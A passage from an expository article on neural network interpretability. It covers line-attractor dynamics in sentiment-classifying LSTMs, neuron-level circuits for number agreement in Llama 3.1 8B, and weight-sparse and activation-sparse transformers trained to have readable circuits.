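That may be how LSTMs classify reviews. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, to label reviews as positive or negative. When they plotted the activity of an LSTM's neurons over the course of a review, the individual curves looked impossible to interpret. But in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components of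 the layer's states accounted for about 90 percent of the variance over 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states varied in many more directions.

To find out what the network does in this small space, they looked for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives no input. They started from states the network visits on real reviews and used an optimiser to minimise the change over one step. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single, nearly straight curve. The curve's main direction lined up with the output weights.

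The state starts near the middle of the line. Words like "amazing" push it towards one end, and words like "horrible" push it towards the other. Neutral words have little effect, and the state stays roughly where it is until the next positive or negative word. At the end of the review, its position on the line determines the label. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in all four types of network and on all three collections of reviews.

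To measure how long the network remembers a word, they replaced its update rule near each fixed point with a linear approximation. If the network reads a word k steps before the end, the word's effect on the final state is

```
effect = Σ_a  λ_a^k × (l_a · p) × r_a
```

where p is the immediate push that the word gives to the state. The sum runs over modes, patterns of activity that each shrink by a constant factor per step. The vector l_a measures how much of the push enters mode a, λ_a is the fraction that survives each step, and r_a is the direction in which that mode changes the state. Memory depends on λ_a being close to 1. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 steps and pointed along the line, the next two lasted about 100, and the rest faded faster. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that distance, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps e^(−175/1000), or 84 percent,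 of the first word's push, while one with a time constant of 100 keeps only 17 percent.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) later confirmed a line of this kind in a GRU, a simpler gated network, trained on an artificial sentiment task. In that task, "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" affects the next four. The network handled these modifiers with additional modes that fade quickly. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N classes have a similar structure with N − 1 dimensions, so three classes give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron.

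The line probably explains more of the decision than any small set of neurons in these networks would. It describes how the network adds up evidence over a whole review, while a list of influential neurons would only identify some of the parts involved. But principal components are ranked by how much the state varies along them, not by how much they affect the decision, so a direction with little variance could still decide difficult reviews. The line is aligned with the output weights, so moving along it does change the output. That makes this possibility less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

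The same architecture may store grammatical number in one or two neurons and sentiment along a line through many because the tasks place different demands on memory. A sentiment network has to keep adding evidence from every part of the review, so its forget gates can all stay open. A number neuron has to store one word and then ignore another of the same kind, which requires closing an input gate at the right moment. By the calculation above, a direction is easily preserved in the first task but may not be in the second whenever the gates have different values. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two networks were also trained differently. Training a network to predict the next word or character can concentrate sentiment in one neuron too, as in OpenAI's review model, although other neurons in that model also carried it.

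### The case for neurons in transformers

Many researchers have concluded that neurons are the wrong units for understanding transformers. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's state as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and study those directions. Arora and colleagues dispute that this is necessary. They tested both neurons and learned directions on number agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

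They used four kinds of sentence, from "the parents" to "the secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they ranked the candidates on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top k, and tested this set on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness measures whether the set is sufficient. All the other candidates take their average values, and the score is the share of the original margin that survives:

```
faithfulness = (margin with only the set − margin with nothing) /
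               (full margin − margin with nothing)
```

"Nothing" means that every candidate has its average value. Completeness measures whether the set is necessary, using the same formula after removing the set and keeping everything else. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

In each feed-forward block of a transformer, every neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, and a matrix of weights then mixes the results. Using the values before the mixing gave sets about 100 times smaller than using the values after it. This is what one would expect if applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately gives individual neurons a special status. But the mixing also compresses many neurons into fewer output values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing coordinates.

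Integrated gradients still gave somewhat larger sets for neurons than for learned directions. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by switching to a score called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that is exact for the given sentence, then multiplies each value by the resulting gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their integrated gradients.

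Two hundred neurons is a tiny part of such a model, but too many to study individually. In another experiment, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the values of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

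These interventions are good evidence about the groups they tested, but weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, 91 percent of the set, which Arora and colleagues left out of the diagram. Choosing neurons for their clear descriptions also makes the circuit look easier to read than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons automatically.

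Their result supports neurons as units of analysis, but it doesn't show that transformers are as concentrated as LSTMs. The 200 neurons they keep have to preserve nearly the whole margin, while changing two neurons in the Gulordava network only has to push the margin below zero, which is much easier to do with a small set.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to have readable neurons instead of looking for a few in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

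They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that replaced as many parts of the model as possible with their average values, much as De Cao and colleagues had done for the LSTM. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and they were also necessary, since removing them severely damaged performance.

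The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, so a small diagram can show all of it. A node is a neuron or a channel through which parts of the model communicate. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

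A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists, and the complete model did fail to close them correctly. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

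Even with this help, reading the circuits was slow. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied, which were chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. At a fixed size, sparser weights make predictions worse. A larger model predicts better and is easier to read, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

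The benefit may extend beyond selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but only the eight with the highest values stay active at each word. To measure how readable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 other texts would activate it.

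| Model | Feed-forward neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same quality of prediction | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent. Width alone explains little of the difference, so most of it comes from the limit on active neurons.

They also searched for sets of neurons that preserve at least 95 percent of the probability of a particular next word when all other feed-forward neurons are set to zero. For 14 of 15 prompts they found such a set of at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Zeroing the other neurons is usually a lenient test, but it is more natural here because more than 99.9 percent of the neurons in each layer are already at zero. In their main example, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for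 something. Removing those 11 still left about a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons could partly replace them.

The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons per layer as an ordinary model that predicted equally well. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 models of different widths and sparsities that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same quality. They consider this a promising tradeoff for larger models, but all 35 models were tiny and were trained on very simple text.

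Neither method has an established counterpart for LSTMs. If the Gulordava network kept only one weight in 1,000, each neuron would have about five of its 5,200 weights, few enough for a person to list. Those five would have to carry all the input to the candidate value and the three gates, so a number neuron might no longer receive enough information to store the subject's number and ignore the next noun.
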